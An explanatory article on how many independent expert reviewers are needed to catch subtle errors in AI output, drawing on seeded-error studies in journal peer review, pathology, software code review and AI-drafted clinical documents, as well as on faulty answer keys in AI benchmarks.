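# How Many Independent Expert Reviewers It Takes to Catch Subtle Errors in AI Output

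## The question and the basic arithmetic

People who build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems often ask human experts to check their output for mistakes. One expert seldom finds them all, so organisers appoint several and must decide how many. The right number depends mostly on how often a single expert finds the kind of error that matters, and on how much the experts miss the same errors. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, software companies and scientific journals, which have dealt with the same problem in human work for decades.

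Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a typical case. They gave four AI systems ten research problems in mathematics that had been solved but not yet published, and sent the answers to specialists. One problem was to determine whether an equation of the kind that describes heat spreading along a rod under random disturbance can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro returned what it presented as a complete proof that it cannot. The proof correctly showed that an equilibrium exists. The harder half was ruling out a second one, and for this the proof relied on a published theorem that holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that there can be exceptions with a total probability of zero. ChatGPT cited the theorem as though it held everywhere, and the argument fails when the exceptions are taken into account.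 All three specialists who read the proof recommended rejection. The organisers remarked that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate.

The organisers assigned two or three reviewers to each answer, depending on how intricate it looked, and ran the grading much as a mathematics journal would. Following custom is reasonable when there is no better guide. Calculating the number of reviewers instead requires an estimate of how often an expert reviewer catches a subtle error.

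### Why developers ask experts at all

Developers often need experts to tell them whether an answer is right. OpenAI tried an earlier set of these problems in February 2026 and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". It at first believed that its proof for the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after commentary from the organisers and analysis by other mathematicians. Its internal review later missed more errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released, and that experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision.

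Proof-checking software now does part of this work. A program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language, and *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that peer review no longer performs that check for problems that can be stated this way. Much AI output still has no formal version, including most medical summaries and safety analyses. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, a check that requires someone who knows the field.

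One missed error can undermine several manuscripts. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that a single sign error in the October release invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction on which two others depended.

Expert attention is also scarce. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes how a reviewer turned back its author's proof without looking for the error, because, in the reviewer's view, such proofs nearly always hide one and few number theorists would agree to search a long paper for it. In software, the strain on reviewers comes from the volume of code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Adding a reviewer to one piece of work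 takes that reviewer away from another, so a panel can be too large as well as too small.

Researchers treat this kind of review as part of scalable oversight, meaning methods meant to keep human supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. They differ on what makes supervision hard. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, describes a point at which people can't cope with what the models generate because the models know more than they do. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, aims to make people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. Bodkin and colleagues also focus on volume, warning that it could overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds expert understanding. When output is hard to understand, adding reviewers helps only if each has some chance of seeing the error, and it worsens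 the shortage of reviewers' attention.

### Terms

A reviewer is a person or AI system that examines finished work and reports errors in it. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of real errors they report. Medical writers call this sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly reports as faulty.

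Misses are counted against the steps that are wrong, and false alarms against the steps that are sound. Suppose an analysis has 100 steps, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer reports eight steps, six of which are wrong. The reviewer has caught six of the ten errors, so the catch rate is 60% and the miss rate is 40%. The other two reports are false alarms, out of 90 sound steps, for a rate of about 2%. False alarms can have mundane causes. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) mentions an apparent error that disappeared once the typeset source was available, because the text extracted from the PDF had lost a bar over a symbol.

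A subtle error here means one that most competent reviewers would miss on an ordinary reading, so its catch rate is below one half. An ordinary reading is one done with the time and care a reviewer would normally give. Whether an error is subtle depends on who is reading. A panel of general mathematicians might well have missed the "almost everywhere" slip that invalidated ChatGPT's proof, but it may have been fairly plain to a specialist in random equations. Some habits of AI writing make subtle errors more likely. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models burying a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, and the reviewers in Abouzaid and colleagues' test repeatedly complained about answers that treated the routine parts meticulously but glossed over the hardest steps.

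Double reading, in which two clinicians interpret the same scan or specimen, uses the smallest possible panel, and medicine has used it enough to provide good data. A seeded error is one that somebody plants on purpose to measure catch rates. Whoever plants the errors knows how many there are and can calculate what share the reviewers catch. That share is uncertain for natural errors because nobody has a full list of them.

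Blinded review and statistical independence are easy to confuse. In a blinded review, no reviewer sees another's verdict before giving their own. (Journals use "double blind" differently, to mean that authors' and referees' names are hidden from each other.) Reviewers' misses are statistically independent if one reviewer's miss makes another's no more likely. An organiser can impose blinding by keeping reviewers apart, but this does not guarantee that their misses will be independent.

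Suppose two doctors in different cities read the same set of scans, and each misses 30% of the tumours. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the tumours. But the doctors trained on the same textbook, which leaves out one unusual form of the disease, and nearly all the tumours that either doctor misses are of that form. The share that both miss is then close to 30%, and the hospital gains almost nothing from the second reading, even though neither doctor saw the other's.

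### A panel in which any one report counts

The simplest rule for a panel is that one report is enough: the organisers treat an error as caught if at least one reviewer reports it. Let each reviewer catch a given error with probability p. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p. Under statistical independence two reviewers both miss it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case somebody reports the error, so

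panel catch rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) used this formula to predict how many faults in a software interface a group of evaluators would find between them.

With p = 0.3, the first reviewer catches 30 errors in every 100. The second catches 30% of the 70 that remain, which adds 21, and the third adds about 15. The ninth adds fewer than two. Because each reviewer catches the same fraction of the errors still left, the number left keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

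To find the panel size for a target catch rate T, solve the formula for n:

n = ln(1 − T) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For p = 0.3 and a target of 95%, this is ln 0.05 divided by ln 0.7, or about 8.4, so the panel needs nine reviewers. The table gives the results for four catch rates and the share of errors that a panel of three would catch at each rate.

| Catch rate of one reviewer (p) | Share caught by three reviewers | Reviewers needed for 95% | Reviewers needed for 99% |
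|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 97% | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 5 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 9 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 29 | 44 |

Subtle errors, as defined above, fall in the part of the table where p is less than 0.5 and the number of reviewers needed rises quickly as p falls. Three reviewers are plenty when each has a 70% chance of catching an error, but when each has only a 10% chance, all three miss it almost three quarters of the time.

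When the catch rate p is small, a panel needs about 3/p reviewers to catch 95% of errors and 4.6/p to catch 99%. Halving p therefore roughly doubles the panel. Moving from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more reviewers at any value of p, apart from rounding. If better-chosen experts or more time per page raised p from 0.1 to 0.3, the 95% target would require 20 fewer reviewers. Overestimating p makes the panel too small. An organiser who assumes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.3 will appoint five people and expect to catch 97% of the errors, but will catch 83%.

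A target catch rate of 95% is the chance of catching any given error, not the chance that the finished document is clean. If a document contains ten errors and the panel catches each with probability 0.95, independently of the rest, the chance of catching all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per error, it is about 90%. The chance of catching every error is the more relevant figure for a proof, because one missed error can invalidate it.

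### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that reviewers are equally skilled, errors are equally hard to find, misses are statistically independent, and false alarms do no harm. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and correcting for them can raise or lower the number of reviewers needed, depending on the assumption.

Unequal skill is the least harmful problem. Two reviewers with catch rates of 0.9 and 0.1 together catch 1 − (0.1 × 0.9) = 91% of errors, whereas two with the same average but equal rates of 0.5 catch 75%. An organiser who puts the panel's average catch rate into the formula will therefore, if anything, appoint too many reviewers. But an organiser who doesn't know which reviewers are weak may by chance choose a small panel made up entirely of weak ones.

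Unequal difficulty is a bigger problem. Suppose there are ten errors, and any reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of the five easy ones and a 10% chance of catching each of the five hard ones. The average catch rate is 0.5, so according to the table, five reviewers should be enough to reach 95%. But five reviewers would catch nearly all of the easy errors and only 41% of the hard ones, or about 70% overall. Reaching 95% would take 22 reviewers. An average catch rate from a mixed batch of errors is therefore a poor guide to the subtle ones, because the obvious ones raise the average.

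Statistical independence is the assumption that organisers most readily take for granted. Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same errors, as two doctors who learned from the same textbook might. Nielsen and Landauer thought it "would seem obvious" that evaluators who inspect an interface separately find problems independently, but they also noted a small discrepancy in their results that a slight positive correlation between evaluators would explain. When reviewers share training, habits or sources, they miss some of the same errors, and the panel catches fewer than the formula predicts.

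The any-one-report rule collects false alarms as well as real errors. Nine reviewers who each wrongly report 5% of sound items would, if independent, together report 37% of them, and someone has to check every report. In code review, Trębacz argues, a comment is worth making only if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the effort of checking it plus the harm it would do if it were wrong. A panel of 29 may reach 95% detection and still give the author more false reports than anyone has time to read.

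## Deciding what counts as an error when experts disagree

Before anyone can measure a reviewer's catch rate, someone has to decide which items are wrong. The reference standard is the verdict that the organisers treat as true. If it is mistaken, the measured catch rate will be wrong too, and so will any panel size calculated from it.

### Where the reference comes from

Later events sometimes show whether a reviewer was right. If a doctor calls a scan clear, and a tumour found a year later turns out to be visible on that scan, the doctor missed it. Such evidence doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgement, but it arrives late and may address a different question from the one they faced. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten breast biopsies on which local pathologists could not agree whether the cells showed atypia, an abnormal appearance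 that falls short of cancer. Before 13 British and Irish specialists reviewed the cases, surgeons had removed more tissue and found neither atypia nor cancer, and the next mammogram was normal. These results could not settle whether the first sample had contained atypia, because the biopsy might have removed all of it. *Lost in digitization* notes that doctors also dispute whether overdiagnosis is a diagnostic error. The term covers abnormalities that meet the criteria for a disease but would never have harmed the patient.

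Organisers who can't wait for an outcome usually ask several experts to judge each item separately and then discuss the ones they disagree on. Experts can reach a consensus on almost any sort of work, but it will contain whatever mistakes they share. Seeding the work with known errors avoids disputed verdicts, though these errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A mechanical test, such as running a program and comparing its output with the correct output, gives repeatable results with little effort, but it covers only what its author thought to test.

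### Agreement beyond chance

When the reference is a consensus, it matters how well the experts agreed in the first place, and a simple percentage can flatter them. Suppose two reviewers each report 10% of items as faulty, choosing at random. Both will pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both will report 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82% without having read anything. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that removes this element of luck:

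kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two reviewers agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. If the two reviewers above agree on 91% of items, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Gomes, Porto and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, compared the original reports on 610 breast specimens with a specialist's later review. The original pathologists and the specialist both found atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth of cells in the milk ducts, in 31 specimens, and neither found it in 516, so they agreed on whether it was present in 547 of 610, or 90%. But the original pathologists found the condition in only 12% of specimens and the specialist in 8%, and at those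 rates chance alone would give 82% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore 0.44, which Gomes and colleagues class as moderate. At least one of the two diagnoses was atypical ductal hyperplasia in 94 specimens, and the other diagnosis matched in only a third of those.

A well-known weakness of kappa is that it falls when one verdict is very common. In *Towards a New Standard*, two pathologists agreed on whether a tumour was present in 97.3% of images, with a kappa of 0.94. They agreed on whether the specimen was suitable for assessment in 98.6% of images, yet kappa was only 0.65. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 53% for tumours and 96% for suitability, which left very little room to do better than chance on suitability. Anyone reporting kappa should therefore also give the underlying counts. A high kappa also doesn't mean that the reviewers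 are right, because they may agree on the same mistake.

### How much pathologists disagree

Two large American studies measured disagreement among pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease by looking at tissue under a microscope. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, used 240 breast biopsies, with one slide for each. Three internationally recognised specialists diagnosed every case independently, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis where they differed. The researchers divided the cases into four sets of 60, and 115 practising pathologists from eight states each read one set, with no time limit. Their 6,900 diagnoses matched the reference 75.3% of the time.

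Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, did the same for 240 skin biopsies of melanocytic growths, which arise from pigment cells and range from ordinary moles to melanoma. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) analysed the same readings, mainly to compare ways of arranging second opinions. It also reports that when 187 pathologists each read 48 cases alone, 47.9% of their diagnoses fell in a different class from the reference.

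| Reference diagnosis | Readings that matched it | Readings that were less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Breast: benign, no atypia | 87% | – |
| Breast: atypia | 48% | 35% |
| Breast: cancer confined to the ducts | 84% | 13% |
| Breast: invasive cancer | 96% | 4% |
| Skin: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 92% | – |
| Skin: moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 63% |
| Skin: severely abnormal mole, or melanoma confined to the surface layer | 40% | 54% |
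| Skin: thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 48% |
| Skin: thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 28% |

Both teams chose a higher proportion of difficult diagnoses than a clinic would see, so the overall rates don't apply to routine work. The rates within each category are more useful. Pathologists nearly always recognised invasive breast cancer and harmless moles, and they disagreed most about the intermediate categories.

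The scale itself explains part of this pattern, because a pathologist can get a middle category wrong in two directions but an end category in only one. It can't explain all of it, though, because overly mild readings alone account for 35% of the atypia cases and 63% of the moderately abnormal moles.

The specialists who set the reference diagnoses for the breast cases also had the most trouble with atypia. Before their discussions, all three agreed on 180 of the 240 cases. Their separate diagnoses matched the eventual consensus 90% of the time, which somewhat overstates their accuracy because their own opinions had shaped that consensus. Atypia made up 30% of the cases but accounted for 43 of the 70 diagnoses that differed from the consensus.

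### Mistakes and vague categories

If a pathologist overlooks a cluster of cancer cells and admits it when a colleague points to them, the first reading was a mistake. Other disagreements remain even after both pathologists have looked at the same features. Elmore and colleagues observe in their breast study that tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, and that medicine divides this range into categories because patients and doctors need a specific diagnosis. Under the criteria Gomes and colleagues used, abnormal growth in the ducts counts as atypia if it is under 2 mm across and as cancer confined to the ducts if it is larger. Two careful pathologists who measure the same growth at 1.9 mm and 2.1 mm will report different diagnoses even though neither has overlooked anything.

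Giving reviewers the same item twice can help show whether disagreement comes from the reviewers or from an unclear boundary between categories. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures for pathologists who re-read breast biopsies six months after first reporting on them. They repeated their own diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, but in only 53% of cases with atypia. Differences in training can't explain these changes, because each pathologist was compared with themselves. Lapses of attention could explain some of them, but lapses should affect invasive cancer as well, so much of the extra inconsistency over atypia probably comes from the unclear boundary.

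An error rate can change several-fold depending on how the organisers treat borderline items. *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy* compared the scan and the biopsy result for 766 cases and at first counted 59 conflicts, or 7.7%. Of these, 46 involved growths whose potential to become cancer is uncertain. Setting those apart left 13 conflicts, or 1.7%.

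### Faulty answer keys in AI tests

The tests that developers use to compare AI systems also need a reference, usually an answer key or automatic checks. SWE-bench is a collection of programming problems taken from real bug reports. An AI system reads the report and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. Some of the original tests rejected good solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that in 2024, three expert software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to filter out the faulty ones. The resulting set of 500 problems, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

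OpenAI later re-examined 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, solutions had to be written in a particular way to pass the tests. For example, one problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests failed any solution without a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

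Those percentages apply to problems chosen because a strong model kept failing them, so faulty ones were bound to be common. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, and even if the other 362 were all sound, 16% of the full set had a serious fault that three experts had missed while looking for faults of that kind. The second review had more reviewers per problem, and the model's repeated failures had narrowed down which problems to check.

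Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across many academic subjects, has a similar history. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse, a research organisation, then audited 321 chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). It found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). It found support for about half and placed about a fifth in a "nuanced" group, where the verdict depends on interpretation (Ríos, 2025).

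Phan and colleagues report lower figures from their own checks. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate also depends on the counting rule and rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count against an answer.

The way the organisers chose questions probably made the problem worse. They wanted questions that the leading AI models got wrong, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models fail all of those but only 20% of the rest. Of every 100 submissions, 5 questions with a wrong key and 19 with a correct one would be accepted, so the share with a wrong key would rise from 5% to 21%.

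In a larger revision, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered all 2,500 questions, keeping 668 unchanged, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the explanation, not the question or answer. Among the problematic items, 37% of the mathematics answers were definitely wrong, whereas the team could not determine whether most of the engineering and humanities answers were right.

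One of their corrections shows how hard it can be to tell a wrong answer from a vague question. The question was about a technique for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the second model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips round the two calculations differently. Zhai and colleagues classed this as incorrect and changed it to always, as the mathematics implies. But the original answer could be a fair description of a real machine, and the question could have been clearer about whether it meant theory or practice.

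### How a faulty reference distorts the catch rate

Suppose a report has 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound steps. The organisers don't know which steps are wrong, so they rely on a panel's list of errors. The list has 100 entries, but it leaves out 20 real errors and includes 20 sound steps.

If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, the reviewer will report 64 of the 80 real errors on the list (80%) and one of the 20 sound steps (5%). That is 65 of the 100 listed steps, so the measured catch rate is 65%, when the true rate is 80%. The reviewer also finds 16 of the 20 errors that the panel missed, and the organisers count all 16 as false alarms. By the formula for statistically independent reviewers, catching 95% of errors takes three reviewers if each catches 65%, and two if each catches 80%.

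The panel's list of errors can also make a reviewer look better than they are. A reviewer with the same training as the panel who made exactly the same mistakes would report every step on the list and nothing else. They would score a 100% catch rate with no false alarms while missing one real error in five, and organisers who trusted that score would conclude that one reviewer is enough. The problem is worst for subtle errors, because the panel is more likely to leave them off the list.

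Zhai and colleagues measured how a faulty reference affected AI systems' scores. On the items where they had changed the question or the answer, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. On the full set, it rose from 33% to 43%, and the other systems they tested gained between about 8 and 12 points. Some of the gain may come from clearer questions. The team also used AI models' answers as evidence when deciding which items were faulty, which could bias the new key in the models' favour.

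### Options for organisers

Organisers can grade errors by their consequences, so that a dispute over a boundary counts for less than a dangerous mistake. The skin study's five classes correspond to treatments. Both classes of invasive melanoma call for removing at least 1 cm of surrounding skin, so confusing them usually matters less than calling either one a harmless mole, which needs no treatment. Experts also disagree about the grades. In *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer*, specialists rated how much 80 discrepancies between pathology reports would affect treatment. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.36 between two medical oncologists and 0.20 between two radiation oncologists. It helps to write down what each grade means, with examples, before the review begins.

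Another option is to record disagreement instead of forcing a verdict. The organisers keep each expert's first judgement and mark the items that remain in dispute, as Zhai and colleagues did when they labelled each uncertain question with the reason for the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. They can then calculate the catch rate with and without the disputed items. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 undisputed errors and reports 12 of 30 disputed items, the catch rate is 65% with the disputed items and 80% without them. Elmore and colleagues planned a similar check for their breast study. In 17 of the 240 cases, the specialists had at first disagreed and their consensus then differed from the most common diagnosis among the 115 pathologists. The researchers repeated the analysis using the pathologists' most common diagnosis as the reference for those cases, and again without those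 cases. The 17 cases make up 7% of the total, so changing their reference could shift the overall agreement rate by about seven percentage points at most.

Organisers who need a firm number can restrict the measurement to errors that anyone competent can confirm, such as a reversed sign or a program that gives the wrong output. The most useful errors are hard to find but easy to confirm, like the "almost everywhere" slip in ChatGPT's proof. A catch rate measured this way may not apply to errors of judgement, such as a poorly chosen method. Organisers should also check any mechanical test before relying on it, which they can do by running it on several correct solutions written in different ways. If the test rejects any of them, they should fix it before scoring anyone with it.

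## Measuring how many errors one reviewer catches

Organisers usually measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors in otherwise sound work. In these experiments, the catch rate for a single reviewer has ranged from 3% to over 60%, depending on the error and on what the organisers asked the reviewer to look for. A rate borrowed from another setting can therefore be badly wrong, so a small test on the kind of work the panel will review is usually worthwhile.

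### Setting up the test

The organisers start with work they have good reason to think is sound, such as a proof that Lean has verified, and insert errors into some of it. These errors should resemble the ones the AI system really makes, so the best source is a log of mistakes from its earlier output. Spreading the errors out helps, because a reviewer who finds one in a passage will read the rest of it more suspiciously.

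Someone who did not plant the errors should then check that a competent person could find them. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) included this check. It studied how often software developers notice security flaws when reviewing code. The team wrote 160 lines of Java code to manage registrations for a website and planted two flaws. One wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log in readable form. The other protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. Two security engineers reviewed the code without knowing what was in it, and both found both flaws. The team then ran 13 pilot reviews and removed other problems that came to light. Otherwise, a reviewer who reported a real but unplanned error would be marked as raising a false alarm.

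The correct and altered items must look alike, and the reviewers shouldn't know how many errors there are. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) set up a test like this for an AI system that grades teaching videos. The system scores each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and explains its scores. The researchers secretly changed some of the scores by at least two points, then showed the system's output for 12 videos to 12 people with teaching experience. They warned these experts that the system could be wrong and told them to verify its scores instead of copying them, but did not mention the altered scores.

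### Scoring the results

A report should count as a catch only if it identifies the planted error. A journal reviewer who rejects a flawed paper because the topic is dull has not caught the flaw. The organisers also need to count reports on items without errors, because a reviewer who reports everything will catch every error.

The experts in Dong and colleagues' test rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with each of the system's scores. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as reporting an error, they caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the 80 scores that were about right. Counting a 3 as well would have left both figures the same or higher. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, since one reviewer may seem better than another only because they report errors more readily. When 30 hired developers searched a small web application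 with seven known security flaws, none found all seven, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

The area under the ROC curve is one measure that doesn't depend on where the organisers draw the line between agreeing and objecting. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen sound item. Someone who guesses scores 0.5, and someone who always rates errors lower than sound items scores 1. Dong and colleagues' experts scored 0.77.

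The test also needs enough errors to measure the rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. By the formula for statistically independent reviewers, catching 95% of errors could then take between five and 19 reviewers. If the reviewer catches 30 of 100, the plausible range narrows to between 22% and 40%, and the panel size to between six and 13.

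Testing more reviewers on the same few errors gives very little idea of how often they would catch a different one. Braz and colleagues had 150 developers review their code, which gives a fairly good idea of how often developers find the two flaws it contained, but only those two.

### What single reviewers catch

Medical journals provided some of the largest tests. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, a catch rate of 25%. No reviewer spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a review of the history of journal refereeing. The trial mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper or when they have to sign their reports, and neither made a significant difference.

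*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors planted in it. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine planted.

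Individual reviewers varied a good deal around those averages. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of journal peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error, and catching one error didn't affect the chance of catching another, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. The extra spread suggests that some reviewers were considerably more skilled than others, or tried harder.

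Software developers who received no special instructions did worse than this in Braz and colleagues' experiment. Of the 33, seven (21%) noticed the outdated password protection in the code they reviewed, and one (3%) noticed the passwords going into the error log. That developer worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about sensitive information in logs.

People who check AI output get similar results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks using an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had what the researchers call a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers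 told participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions, but the participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

This figure counts repairs, so it leaves out anyone who noticed a defect but failed to fix it. The rate rose with self-rated skill, from 17% of the silent defects for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the rate.

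Organisers need to test reviewers, because reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they caught an error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who submitted code with a silent defect still in it rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Their confidence was hardly any higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better guide. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher on the task where they succeeded.

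In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts that contained errors. The errors included false statements and harmful omissions. The doctors' catch rate of about a third is close to what Schroter and colleagues found for journal reviewers, although the two tasks have little in common.

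### Differences between types of error

A trial in a children's emergency department provides the clearest evidence that one average isn't enough. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that either doctors assembled from standard templates or an AI model drafted for a doctor to approve. The final analysis included 117 cases, 58 of which had AI drafts, and doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing them.

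The drafts contained two main kinds of mistake. The model had added 22 statements that nothing in the child's record supported, and the doctors removed 18 of them (82%). It had also written out 22 medical abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors corrected only six (27%). A doctor who has just treated a child will probably notice a symptom that the child never had, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to skim past because it is a real medical term where the reader expects one. None of the discrepancies in the final records was serious.

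Combining the two kinds gives a catch rate of 24 out of 44, or 55%. At that rate, it would take four statistically independent reviewers to catch 95% of errors. But those four would catch only about 72% of the wrong abbreviations, and catching 95% of those would take ten. Yesil also points out that the number of edits a doctor makes doesn't measure the errors they overlooked, so a hospital has to compare the drafts with the final records.

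Bigger errors are easier to catch. When Dong and colleagues moved a score by two points, the experts objected 29% of the time, compared with 41% for three points and 55% for four. They also caught overly generous scores more often (51%) than overly harsh ones (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues found an even wider range between tasks. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in a program that added up a customer's charges and refunds, but only 8% in another of the six tasks.

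Omissions are a particular worry in medical notes. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write up medical consultations, points out that they are harder to notice than false statements, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that found one invention and six omissions. The invention was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and of the six doctors who used that draft, all but the least experienced deleted it. Omissions are also harder to define. When the same doctors wrote notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, they left out the item missing from the AI draft 21 times out of 36, which suggests that many of these omissions were not really errors.

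One of the most serious errors in a clinical trial paper is biased randomisation, in which chance does not properly decide which patients receive which treatment. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers caught it more often than any other planted error, but many still missed it. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper identified the problem, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

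### Planted errors and natural ones

A catch rate for planted errors applies to natural errors only if the two are about equally hard to find. Planted errors can be easier to find, because the organisers have to understand an error to plant it and usually want to be sure it is an error. This tends to exclude errors that experts argue about or that nobody knows to look for.

In their test, Dong and colleagues planted only errors that a reviewer could verify from the video itself. This was sensible, since they could not have blamed an expert for missing any other kind. But one of the videos, about how cells divide to make eggs and sperm, already contained an error that could not be verified that way. The narrator said that DNA is copied during the first stage of division, but the cell copies it beforehand. None of the 12 experts caught this error, compared with an average catch rate of 44%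 for planted errors. When they first scored the videos, before seeing the AI system's output, they all accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they did not know enough about the subject to judge.

Two reported detection rates for natural errors in medical papers are below the 25% to 33% that journal reviewers achieved with planted errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a finding that reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that mentions a case in which 260 readers missed 95% of 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. The comparison is rough, because the errors were of different kinds and the 260 readers may not have been looking for mistakes.

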